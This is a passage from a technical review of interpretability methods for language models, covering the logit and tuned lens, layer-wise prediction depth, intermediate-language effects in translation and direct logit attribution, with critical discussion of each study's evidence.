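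The depth at which a lower-ranked token settles helps indicate whether it is correct. When GPT-2's top-1 token was wrong, its second choice was the true next token 32 per cent of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17 per cent if it settled only at the last layer.

### Common words in the early layers

Lioubashevski and colleagues warn that the tuned lens could hide changes in the lower ranks, because its training pulls every layer towards the final distribution. But Gupta and colleagues chose the tuned lens because the logit lens decodes early layers poorly. They tracked four models' predictions (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) for the next token of Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They also grouped the vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia into the ten most frequent tokens, the next 90, the next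 900 and the rest. The ten most frequent make up 23 to 25 per cent of the text.

In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top-1 predictions after the first layer, but only about 33 per cent at the output. Even the output figure is higher than their share of the text, because counting only the most probable token favours common ones. If "the" has a probability of 10 per cent and each of twenty nouns has 4.5 per cent, the top-1 prediction is "the", even though the next token will be one of the nouns 90 per cent of the time.

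When the first layer's top-1 token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, the final top-1 token was different about 80 per cent of the time. This rose to close to 100 per cent when the first layer's token was outside the hundred most frequent. The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". The early layers predict common words while the model has little information about the context, and later layers replace most of them.

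The 80 per cent error rate should be compared with that of a decoder that ignores the hidden state and always predicts the model's most common output. If that output made up 8 per cent of positions, the decoder would be wrong 92 per cent of the time, and a rate of 80 per cent would suggest that the first layer already contains information specific to the passage.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) offers a rough check of this on a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens and scoring each layer against the true next token. When the tuned lens decoded the embedding, before any layer had run, it was right 3.5 per cent of the time. Always guessing "the" would do about as well, since Gupta and colleagues report that the word makes up 4 to 5 per cent of Wikipedia text. After one layer the tuned lens was right 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.0 per cent at the output, so the first layer had added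 only a little information about the next token.

In the same measurements, the tuned lens passed half of the final accuracy after the eighth of twelve layers and the logit lens after the ninth, so the choice of decoder shifted the apparent timing by one layer. Later changes do not always improve a prediction. The true token ranked first under the tuned lens at some layer in 46.9 per cent of cases, but in about 8 per cent of cases it ranked first at an earlier layer and not in the final output. Some of those early matches were probably accidental.

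### The decoder's guess or the model's

Gupta and colleagues attribute the early guesses to pretraining. They argue that a common word is the best guess when information is scarce, so training should lead a model to guess one. But pretraining does not reward the first layer for guessing well, whereas tuned-lens training scores the decoder at every layer. If a layer contains no useful information, the best decoder returns the model's average output, which ranks the same common token first at every position. The tuned lens could therefore produce common words even if the model had made no guess.

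One of the paper's several checks for such a bias compares average token probabilities in Pythia-6.9B. Even in early layers, the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability as the final output did, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on common tokens. That is true on average, but a decoder that ignored the hidden state and always output the model's average probabilities would also pass this test. If the model gave "the" 6 per cent on average and every other token less, this decoder would give "the" 6 per cent at every position and always rank it first.

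In another check, they trained new tuned lenses and cut the updates for "the" by a factor of 1,000, to about the rate for a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" was still the second most common top-1 token in the early layers. This is good evidence against the worry that frequent tokens dominate the early layers only because they dominate the training loss. It is weaker evidence that the early predictions come from the model rather than the lens, because the other nine of the ten most frequent tokens kept their full influence on training and may have raised "the" too.

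Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give a reason to expect this. In every model family they examined, including the Pythia models up to 6.9B, a single direction in the space of the unembedding matrix encodes how common each token is. A vector d along that direction decodes to roughly the frequency of each token in a large body of text:

softmax(W_U d) ≈ p_frequency

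Moving a hidden state along d raises all the common tokens together. If the tuned lens's learned constant pointed in this direction to fit the other nine tokens, "the" would rise too, even with hardly any updates of its own.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that common words dominate only in the early layers, whereas a biased decoder would return them at every layer because all the layers' decoders have the same training loss. But a decoder can extract the least from the early layers, so a biased decoder would also produce this pattern.

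The comparison with the logit lens does not settle the question either. The logit lens gives mostly rarer tokens in the same layers. The paper is probably right to treat this as a failure of the logit lens, because it matches the model's average output so badly there, but this does not show that the tuned lens reveals a guess. Removing the learned constant from these decoders, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counting how many common words remained would be a more direct test than changing the updates for one token.

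There is better evidence that models fall back on word frequency at the output. Liu and colleagues split the final state, after normalisation, into a multiple λ of d and a remainder at right angles to it. The output probability of a token w is then proportional to

p_frequency(w)^λ × L(w)

where L(w) depends only on the remainder. Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. The frequency term favours it by 100 to 1 if λ is 1, by 10 to 1 if λ is 0.5, and not at all if λ is 0. Over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell quickly as context accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. In Llama-3.1-70B it even became negative, which means that the model was suppressing common tokens.

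These results make guess-then-refine plausible, since early layers have had few chances to gather context through attention. But Liu and colleagues measured λ on the final state. Measuring it after each layer would test guess-then-refine without a trained decoder, although drift in the encoding could distort the early values. For now, the first-layer figures are better evidence that a linear decoder can learn little about the next token at that layer than that the model forms an early prediction which later layers replace.

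### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues also grouped positions by the word class of the final prediction. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

Sorting by the final token favours determiners. A decoder that always returned "the" would match at the first layer whenever the final prediction was "the", even though it had found nothing in the hidden state. When the final prediction is a very common word, an early layer often already ranks it first, but the 80 per cent replacement rate shows that very common words ranked first in early layers are usually not the final prediction.

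The researchers repeated the measurement using the layer at which the token last rose to rank 1, which corresponds to prediction depth, and found a similar order. This excludes brief accidental matches but doesn't fix the basic problem. If a decoder returns "the" by default in early layers, the prediction will appear to have settled from the start whenever the final output is also "the".

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides stronger evidence because it found that rare tokens settle later with both the logit lens and trained decoders. The logit lens tends to give common tokens too little weight in early layers, which should make them appear to settle late, while trained decoders probably make them appear to settle early. Common words therefore probably settle earlier, but the gap of 15 layers between determiners and nouns may be exaggerated.

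### Answers of several tokens

For factual questions, the layer at which a token becomes the top prediction depends on the token's position in the answer. Given "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a model may answer "New York City", which takes three tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached rank 1 near layer 27 on average, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. This makes sense because once "New York" is in the text, predicting "City" requires little knowledge of the statue.

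The three averages come from different sets of questions because Gupta and colleagues counted only correct predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, this left 409 questions for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third, so more than half of the questions in the third-token average are missing from the first-token average. The imbalance was greater in GPT-2 XL, with 98 questions for the first token and 631 for the third. Using only questions where the model got the whole answer right would remove this problem.

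The imbalance probably does not create the whole pattern, since a similar pattern appeared in a separate analysis of wrong answers. A second language model, Gemini 2.5, identified which wrong answers were attempts at a fact and where each one ended. In both two-token and three-token answers, the last token still appeared at an earlier layer than the first.

Another of the paper's findings did not hold for wrong answers in that analysis. Among correct answers, the first token of a longer answer appeared later than a single-token answer, near layer 25 rather than layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and near layer 25 rather than layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it starts. Among wrong answers, multi-token answers did not need more layers on average than single-token ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that wrong facts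 take less effort to recall, but the difference among correct answers may also come partly from the questions in each group. Vocabularies tend to give common words their own token, so single-token answers may be more familiar to the model.

Apart from an experiment on multiple-choice questions that moves hidden states between prompts, all these findings depend on the tuned lens.

### What the later layers add

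To study what the later layers do, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten school mathematics problems, ran it again with one layer left out, and measured how much this changed the update from each layer that followed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed those updates substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the output about as much. The late layers matter for the prediction, but they seem to work largely independently of each other.

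The researchers then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few at the very top. This suggests that the first half produces information the model reuses later in the text, while most of the second half works on predicting the immediate next token. The researchers reported the maximum effect over positions and prompts, so even occasional use of a late layer should have shown up. However, they tested only ten problems of a single kind, so there may be exceptions.

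Around the middle of the network, updates also become much smaller relative to the residual stream, and they grow again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, updates tend to point against the existing hidden state, which suggests that they remove information. After the middle, they tend to point in the same direction as it, strengthening what is already there.

Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half the layers to adjust probabilities when only the few most probable tokens matter in practice. Lioubashevski and colleagues are more cautious about calling layers redundant. They note that layer-removal studies usually check only whether the top-1 token stays the same, while sampled text also depends on the tokens ranked below it.

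The two groups who studied depth most directly appear to disagree about whether models use more layers for harder predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that they do. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase when they compared mathematics problems of different levels and questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. Both results could be correct, because Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later positions over a whole answer. Many individual tokens within a hard problem are easy, and a decoder may find an easy token early even though the model still runs every layer. The architecture does not seem to fix the depth used, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

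Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a more detailed division of the layers, based on experiments that deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. In their account, the earliest layers combine tokens with their local context, and the next ones build features of the task and of the things the text mentions. Around the middle, hidden states start to align with the vocabulary and the model forms candidate predictions. The last layer sharpens the distribution by removing features that are no longer needed.

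If this is right, the layer where readable predictions first appear in a grid partly reflects a change of encoding. The models also kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy after these deletions and swaps, without any retraining. A layer where the top-1 token changes may therefore be unnecessary for the final prediction, because other layers can often make up for its absence.

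### Speech, proteins and mixtures of experts

In two 28-layer models that take speech as input, the meaning of a request could be decoded several layers before the reply. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* trained linear classifiers to recognise what a speaker wanted, such as turning a light on or off. In both Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, the classifiers' accuracy jumped at layer 7 and began to fall after layer 14, while the logit lens came close to the final prediction only after layer 21. The classifiers used an average over all the audio positions, but the logit lens used only the last position, so part of the delay may be the layers it takes for information to reach that position.

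Early and late layers play different roles in protein models, as they do in Llama 3.1 70B. Siji and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test on 26 models from seven families, some of which fill in masked amino acids instead of predicting the next one. Skipping an early layer usually changed later computations more than skipping a late one did. In the ESM2 family, this difference appeared in the model with 35 million parameters and grew with model size up to the largest, with 15 billion. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the layers with the least effect were instead mainly the earliest ones.

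One of the families, ProGen3, uses a mixture of experts, the same routed design as gpt-oss-120b. It showed the same general pattern as the others, but the pattern did not become stronger in larger models. Siji and colleagues connect this to findings that mixture-of-experts language models make better use of their depth. Csordás and colleagues similarly report that MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts transformer that reuses the same layers, used more of its depth than a standard transformer, but they compared the two on only four mathematics examples.

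None of the four models Gupta and colleagues studied is a mixture-of-experts model or one of the newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They leave reasoning models to future work. Chen and colleagues took measurements on gpt-oss-120b, which is both, but these do not show whether the order from common words to content words holds in that model.

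## When intermediate layers disagree with the output

A middle layer sometimes decodes to something the model never writes. It may decode to the right answer to a question the model then gets wrong, or to an English word when the model is about to write a Chinese one. This can happen because later layers replace a prediction that was already in place. It can also happen because the decoder misreads the hidden state or carries out a step that the model has not taken. Another possible cause is the vocabulary. A decoder can only return tokens from it, so if a hidden state represents something that has no token of its own, the decoder returns the closest tokens available.

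### Wrong examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt, all mislabeled according to a fixed swap. In sentiment classification, for example, every positive sentence was labeled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". The researchers then applied the logit lens to 11 models on 14 datasets.

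In the early layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, accuracy was about the same with correct and with wrong examples. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. With wrong examples, predictions decoded after layer 16 averaged 47.7 per cent accuracy, and those at the output averaged 37.4 per cent. With correct examples, the averages were 64.0 and 65.5 per cent. Halawi and colleagues call this pattern overthinking, because stopping early would have given better answers when the examples were wrong.

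The earlier layers were only partly resistant to the wrong examples. GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with wrong examples than with correct ones at the output, and already 16 points lower after layer 16. Stopping early also helped much less in GPT-2 XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points), with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each average. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the paper reports it in all 11 models. Llama 2 7B, for example, was more accurate after 19 layers than at the output on all 14 datasets.

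The researchers used a calibrated score to correct for the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens. In a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above its median for the dataset. Suppose a layer gives "Positive" a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 for every sentence, with a median of 0.8. A positive sentence where "Positive" gets 0.85 then counts as right, and so does a negative sentence where it gets 0.75. This removes the effect of the layer's fixed preference for "Positive" on the score. But the layer's top-1 token is still "Positive" for every sentence, so a middle layer can have higher calibrated accuracy without its top-1 token being correct more often.

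*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* extended the experiment to more models and, according to Halawi and colleagues, found overthinking in BLOOM-560M, among others. The logit lens works badly on BLOOM, so a trained decoder was needed. The result also makes decoder error less likely as the general explanation, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output and should, if anything, hide a disagreement with it. However, it is trained on ordinary text, not on prompts full of wrong labels.

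Removing parts of the model gives the best evidence that the disagreement comes from the model itself rather than from the way its intermediate layers are decoded. When Halawi and colleagues removed only the attention heads after layer 16 in GPT-J, accuracy on prompts with wrong examples rose to 47.6 per cent, almost as much as when they removed the late layers entirely. Removing only the late feed-forward blocks gave 38.0 per cent. The late feed-forward blocks still ran without the late attention heads, so the improvement did not depend on decoding the hidden state at layer 16.

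The researchers then used a toy dataset to pick five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and make those labels more likely. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly labelled examples and prompts with wrongly labelled ones by an average of 38.9 per cent across the 14 real datasets. Late attention heads therefore copy wrong labels from the prompt, though these five account for less than half of the gap.

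It is less clear that the model loses a "correct" answer, because a prompt with 40 consistently swapped labels could be a request to swap them. The model does seem to follow the pattern. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly picked the swapped label as the number of examples grew, which random confusion would not explain. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer beat chance when given wrong examples. Their advantage had therefore come from the ordinary meaning of the label words, whereas the final output follows the examples. The researchers argue that copying is harmful in realistic cases, such as when a programmer consistently uses the wrong name for a method and the model repeats the mistake.

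### Letter counts

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that models also lose correct answers when they count letters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answer is always 1, 2 or 3. The paper tested base and instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models gave each of the three answers about equally often.

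Yet linear classifiers could recover the count from the hidden state at the word's last token. In most layers, they were above 80 per cent accurate on words they had not been trained on, and they worked whether or not the model's own answer was right. The paper concludes that models compute the correct count but fail to express it.

The classifier results do not fully support that conclusion. Suppose a hidden state records that the first half of a word contains one "p" and that the second half contains another. A linear classifier can add the two, even if the model never does. The model also predicts the count at the last token of the prompt, not the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, classifiers trained at the end of the prompt were less accurate, at below 80 per cent, so some of the information did not reach the position where the model makes its prediction.

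To find where the right count disappears, the paper applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and tracked the gap between two probabilities:

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

The gap grew mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the paper attributes 4 percentage points to the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 to the last layer's attention and 8 to the last layer's feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

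The paper describes this as suppression of the correct answer, but the gap between the wrong answer's probability and the correct answer's can grow without suppression. Suppose the correct count is 2, and a middle layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.01 each. If the output gives "1" 0.60 and "2" 0.30, the gap has risen from 0 to 0.30 even though the correct answer has become 30 times more probable. In a sample of wrong answers, the gap must be positive at the output, because the model's answer is more probable there than the correct one. If the logit lens gives both counts almost no probability until late in the network, the gap has to appear late.

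If a model almost always answers "1", its late layers may simply favour "1", and the same components would then help whenever "1" is correct. Comparing right and wrong answers would test this, but the logit-lens analysis includes only wrong ones. Activation patching gives the suppression claim some support. Restoring one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B to its state on a prompt with the correct count moved the output away from that count, by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. But this is only one head, and the logit-lens figures do not show that any layer ranked the right count first. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from comparing a trained classifier with the output, rather than the model's earlier predictions with its later ones.

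### English on the way to Chinese

In multilingual models, the intermediate token is often a correct translation in the wrong language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. The prompt contained no English, but for "fleur" the intermediate layers decoded to "flower" before the model correctly output "花". English makes up 89.7 per cent of Llama 2's training data, compared with 0.13 per cent for Chinese.

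The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from each layer distribution. They also used German and Russian source words, a task in which the model repeats a word, and another in which it fills in a missing word. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three stages:

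| Layers | Entropy of the layer distribution | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The smaller models, with 32 and 40 layers, followed a similar course. Initial tests on Mistral-7B gave the same result.

Wendler and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the middle layers represent concepts that do not belong to any language. In their account, these concepts lie closer to English output tokens than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. The result might instead suggest that the model thinks in English and translates at the end, as a news article they quote claimed about a chatbot's Estonian.

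As a small example of how this could work, ignore normalisation and suppose a hidden state has two components. The first represents the idea of a flower, and the second represents the language, with positive values for Chinese and negative values for English. Let the unembedding row for "flower" be (2, −1) and the row for "花" be (1, 1). The state (2, 0) contains the idea but no language. Its logits are 4 for "flower" and 2 for "花", so "flower" gets 88 per cent of the probability that the two tokens share. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 2 and 4, and "花" gets 88 per cent instead. The logit lens would show English first and then Chinese, although no layer made the language component negative.

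The main evidence for this account is a measure called token energy. It compares how closely a hidden state h lines up with the unembedding rows u with how closely those rows line up with one another:

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u_v) over tokens v / mean of cos²(u_v, u_w) over pairs of tokens v, w

A token energy of 1 would mean the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token. In the 80-layer model, token energy stayed around 0.2 until layer 70, so most of the hidden state pointed in directions with little effect on the logits. Wendler and colleagues suggest that these directions hold context and other information that later layers need, including the target language.

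Token energy doesn't show which of the two interpretations is right. It rose to only about 0.3 in the last ten layers, where the model was producing Chinese. If a state with an energy of 0.3 can represent a definite Chinese word, one with an energy of 0.2 might represent a definite English word. The measure shows that the middle layers contain much more than an English token, but they could contain one too.

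English words with two meanings would provide a more direct test. The French "rive" means the bank of a river. If the model passed through the English word "bank", it might sometimes translate "rive" as the Chinese word for a financial bank. If it passed through the concept of a riverbank, it should not make this mistake more often than it would for other words. But a model could also avoid the mistake by storing the English word with enough context to tell the meanings apart.

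The token set also affects how strongly English appears. In the word-repetition task, English still appeared before German, French and Russian, but Chinese rose at least as fast as English. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that a language with its own whole-word tokens needs less of a detour through English. The same pattern could arise without any detour, because a decoder cannot show a word as a single token if the vocabulary has no token for it.

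The choice of decoder also affects what the intermediate layers appear to predict. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could learn to convert an English-leaning intermediate state directly into the final Chinese token.

### Other languages and scripts

If intermediate layers favor English because of the training data, a model trained on a different mix of languages should behave differently. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Cohere trained Aya-23-8B on 23 languages in more balanced proportions, while Llama 3.1-8B was trained mainly on English and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. They used the logit lens on translation tasks in 13 languages and added up the probabilities of synonyms within each language.

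When Aya translated from English to Chinese, tokens from several languages, including Japanese, appeared in layers 20 to 27. Llama showed mostly English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA showed mostly Chinese through most of the network. English was still the main intermediate language in Aya, so balanced training seems to have weakened the English pattern without removing it.

English was also the source language in these examples, so an English token in the middle layers might just reflect the word in the prompt. The French-to-Chinese prompts that Wendler and colleagues used do not have this problem. Chinese-LLaMA differs from ordinary Llama 2 in its training, and its developers also added about 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary. Its intermediate layers could therefore decode to Chinese partly because the vocabulary contains more Chinese tokens.

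Trinley and colleagues take the Japanese tokens as a sign that Aya draws on related languages. But Japanese and Chinese are not closely related, and they mainly share characters and borrowed vocabulary. The researchers tried to limit overlap between the word lists, but acknowledge that some probably remains between the two languages. A shared character could therefore count as Japanese when the model is just approaching the Chinese answer. Counting only words with no characters in common would distinguish between the two explanations.

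Intermediate predictions can also be in a different script from the output. *The Latin Substrate* asked models to convert words from one script to another without translating them. In one example, Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced "kaduva", into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between about layers 20 and 40, the logit lens gave the Latin-script pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before it gave the Devanagari characters.

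To measure how common this was, the study calculated the share of generation steps at which a Latin-script piece of the target word had a probability above 0.1. It used about 130 words, five target scripts and five models. Latin pieces appeared regularly in the last ten layers of all five models, and were more common than earlier research had found for translation, repetition and gap-filling tasks. This makes sense if the models use some representation of sound, because changing the script preserves a word's pronunciation.

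The tokenizer's vocabulary may exaggerate the role of the Latin script. Newer tokenizers, such as the one in Llama 3, split many Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own. A state that represents the sound "ka" then has a matching Latin token but perhaps no complete Devanagari one. Split characters cannot be the full explanation, since Llama 2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters and still showed the Latin pieces first.

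The paper treats these readings as evidence of what one can decode, not of what causes the output, and its causal experiments address a different question. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the model answer romanized Hindi prompts in Devanagari every time, so those heads can control the choice of script. Setting ten such heads to zero on Devanagari prompts switched 20 per cent of the answers to Latin script. This is consistent with Latin being a default, but it does not show that the model spells a word in Latin letters before producing it in Devanagari.

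### Thoughts that never reach the text

A hidden state can also contain the result of a calculation that the model does not write down. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", they applied the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a hidden state tends to make a model output, either immediately or later. The lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it gave "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

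Nine and seven are the correct results of squaring 3 and then subtracting 2, and they appear in that order. Neither word belongs in the copied sentence. The disagreement with the next token therefore doesn't indicate a mistake by the model or the lens. The hidden state seems to hold both the result of the calculation and the text to be copied, and only the text determines the next token.

A second example used the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model wrote out the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts", "consciousness" and similar words. The readings switched to the predicted next token only in the final few layers. Gurnee and colleagues call these layers the "motor" part of the network, by analogy with the parts of the brain that control movement. Unlike in the few-shot experiment, the late change does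 not mean that one answer replaced another, because "halfway" describes progress through the count, while "three" is a number in it.

Such examples could be lucky finds, so the researchers repeated the test with many categories of things, calculations and line lengths. The target almost never ranked first in the lens unless the prompt told the model to think about it. With that instruction, it ranked first in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. For the categories and calculations, a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. This rule is generous, but it also applied to the trials without an instruction, which produced almost no successes.

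Telling the model to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often than telling the model to think about it. Merely mentioning a concept could work almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. So when "orange" appears in the lens after the model is told to concentrate on citrus fruits, it may be little more than an association with the words in the prompt. The arithmetic example is harder to explain this way, because the prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven". Causal evidence also supports some lens readings, since swapping one concept for another in the hidden state can change what the model later reports.

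A concept can also affect the output without appearing among the lens's top tokens. In another test, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict that word, it gave a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's top ten tokens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model clearly used the grammatical information both times, so a concept's absence from the top tokens is weak evidence that a layer lacks that information.

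Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, so the layer where "arithmetic" first becomes readable may not be the layer where the model first detects the task. The lens only identifies single-token concepts, so it could miss a calculation whose result takes several tokens to write. The few concepts it identifies at any one time account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and the rest may include other intermediate steps that have no convenient word.

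### A word that arrives late

Sometimes the correct token ranks low in the middle layers even when it looks obvious from the text. In the "plasma" example from *interpreting GPT*, the text first explains what people mean "when people say plasma" and then continues with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repeated phrase makes the answer easy to find.

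At the position of the first "plasma", the layers kept ranking the word unusually high even though it was no longer the token to predict. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising words so that later positions can copy them. But this guess did not explain why, in another passage, GPT-2 preserved "G" and "PT" poorly when "GPT" first appeared.

The delay may occur because the word has to move between two positions. The prediction after the second "say" depends on the hidden states at that position, which are separate from those at the first "plasma". Until an attention head transfers the word, the middle layers at the second "say" may contain no trace of it. The delay would then occur in the model itself, and the decoder would be right to rank the word low in those layers.

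The disagreement could also come from the decoder. An attention head might have copied the word much earlier, in a form that the output head could not yet decode, and the logit lens cannot distinguish this from late copying. Blocking attention from the second position to the first "plasma", one layer at a time, would help separate the two cases. If blocking it only in the last few layers removed the prediction, the copying must have happened there. If blocking it in the middle layers removed the prediction, the word was probably copied earlier than the lens suggests.

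The post's other example suggests that copying happens somewhat earlier. When a text repeated itself, the repetition showed up in the upper half of GPT-2 but not in the lower half, even after several rounds. The copying of wrong labels that Halawi and colleagues found also happens after the early layers. In GPT-J, late attention to the prompt made the answers worse, but in the "plasma" example copying from the prompt gave the right word. A late change in the top-1 token is therefore weak evidence of whether the earlier or the later prediction is better.

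## Finding what changed a prediction and testing it by intervention

A prediction trajectory shows the layer after which the top-1 token changes, but not which part of that layer changed it. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the final logits into contributions from blocks, attention heads and individual neurons. This split only suggests a cause. To test it, one has to alter the component or the hidden state and see whether the output changes as expected.

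### Direct logit attribution

In the toy model used to introduce the logit lens, the state before the last layer is (1, 2). The last layer adds (2, −1), which makes the final state (3, 1) and changes the top-1 token from "dog" to "cat". Direct logit attribution measures how much the earlier state and the last layer's addition each contribute to the final logits.

The unembedding is linear, so the logits of a sum of vectors are the sum of their separate logits. The final normalisation is not linear, because the number it divides by depends on the whole vector. Direct logit attribution therefore calculates that number once, from the actual final state, and uses it for every term. With RMSNorm, a term c contributes the following amount to the logit difference between tokens a and b:

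contribution(c) = (u_a − u_b) · (g ⊙ c) / s

Here u_a and u_b are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, g is the learned scale, ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component, and s is the root mean square of the final state.

In the toy model, s is √((9 + 1)/2), or 2.24, and there is no learned scale. The row for "cat" minus the row for "dog" is (1, −1). The last layer's update therefore contributes (2 + 1)/2.24, or 1.34, and the earlier state contributes (1 − 2)/2.24, or −0.45. The two add up to 0.89, the model's final cat-minus-dog difference.

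With the logit lens, the difference before the last layer is −0.63, so the rise across that layer is 1.53, not the 1.34 found by attribution. The update also makes the vector longer, so normalization divides by a larger number and shrinks the earlier state's preference for "dog" from 0.63 to 0.45. Deleting the update would undo both effects and change the output by the full 1.53. Attribution and deletion can therefore give different numbers even for the last block in a network.

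Attributing a difference between two logits is safer than attributing a single logit, because a block that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the top-1 token changes between layers, the natural pair is the logits of the old and new tokens.

Each block's output is a sum over attention heads or neurons, so the split can continue inside the block. In the prompt about the capital of Japan, where one attention block made "Tokyo" much more probable, Katz and Belinkov looked at the block's two largest heads. One decoded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, the other decoded to "cities", and neither had "Tokyo" as its top token.

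Two heads can together make a token the top prediction even if neither ranks it first, because their contributions to the logits add. Suppose one head gives "Yamato", "Tokyo" and "cities" logits of 3, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 2 and 3. The totals are 3, 4 and 3, so "Tokyo" leads. A search only for heads that rank "Tokyo" first would miss both.

A large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons, and most of them do little on any given prompt. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that traces a prediction back through the network, keeping only the connections that contributed most at each step. A user can then select a block, head or neuron along that route and see which tokens it promotes and suppresses. In one example, a small OPT model is told that a war began in 1732 and has to complete the year it ended. The feed-forward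 block in layer 10 promotes tokens for numbers above 32.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final state, so it misses any effect the component has by changing the input of later layers.

Suppose the toy model's hidden state has a third component that the unembedding ignores. An early layer sets this component to 1, and the last layer adds (2, −1) to the first two components only if the third is 1. Attribution gives the last layer all the credit for "cat" and the early layer none. But if the early layer didn't set the third component to 1, the last layer would add nothing and the model would answer "dog".

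The problem is worse for early layers, because more computation follows them. Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments suggest that much of what the first half of a model does is supply information to later computations, and direct attribution would leave most of that out.

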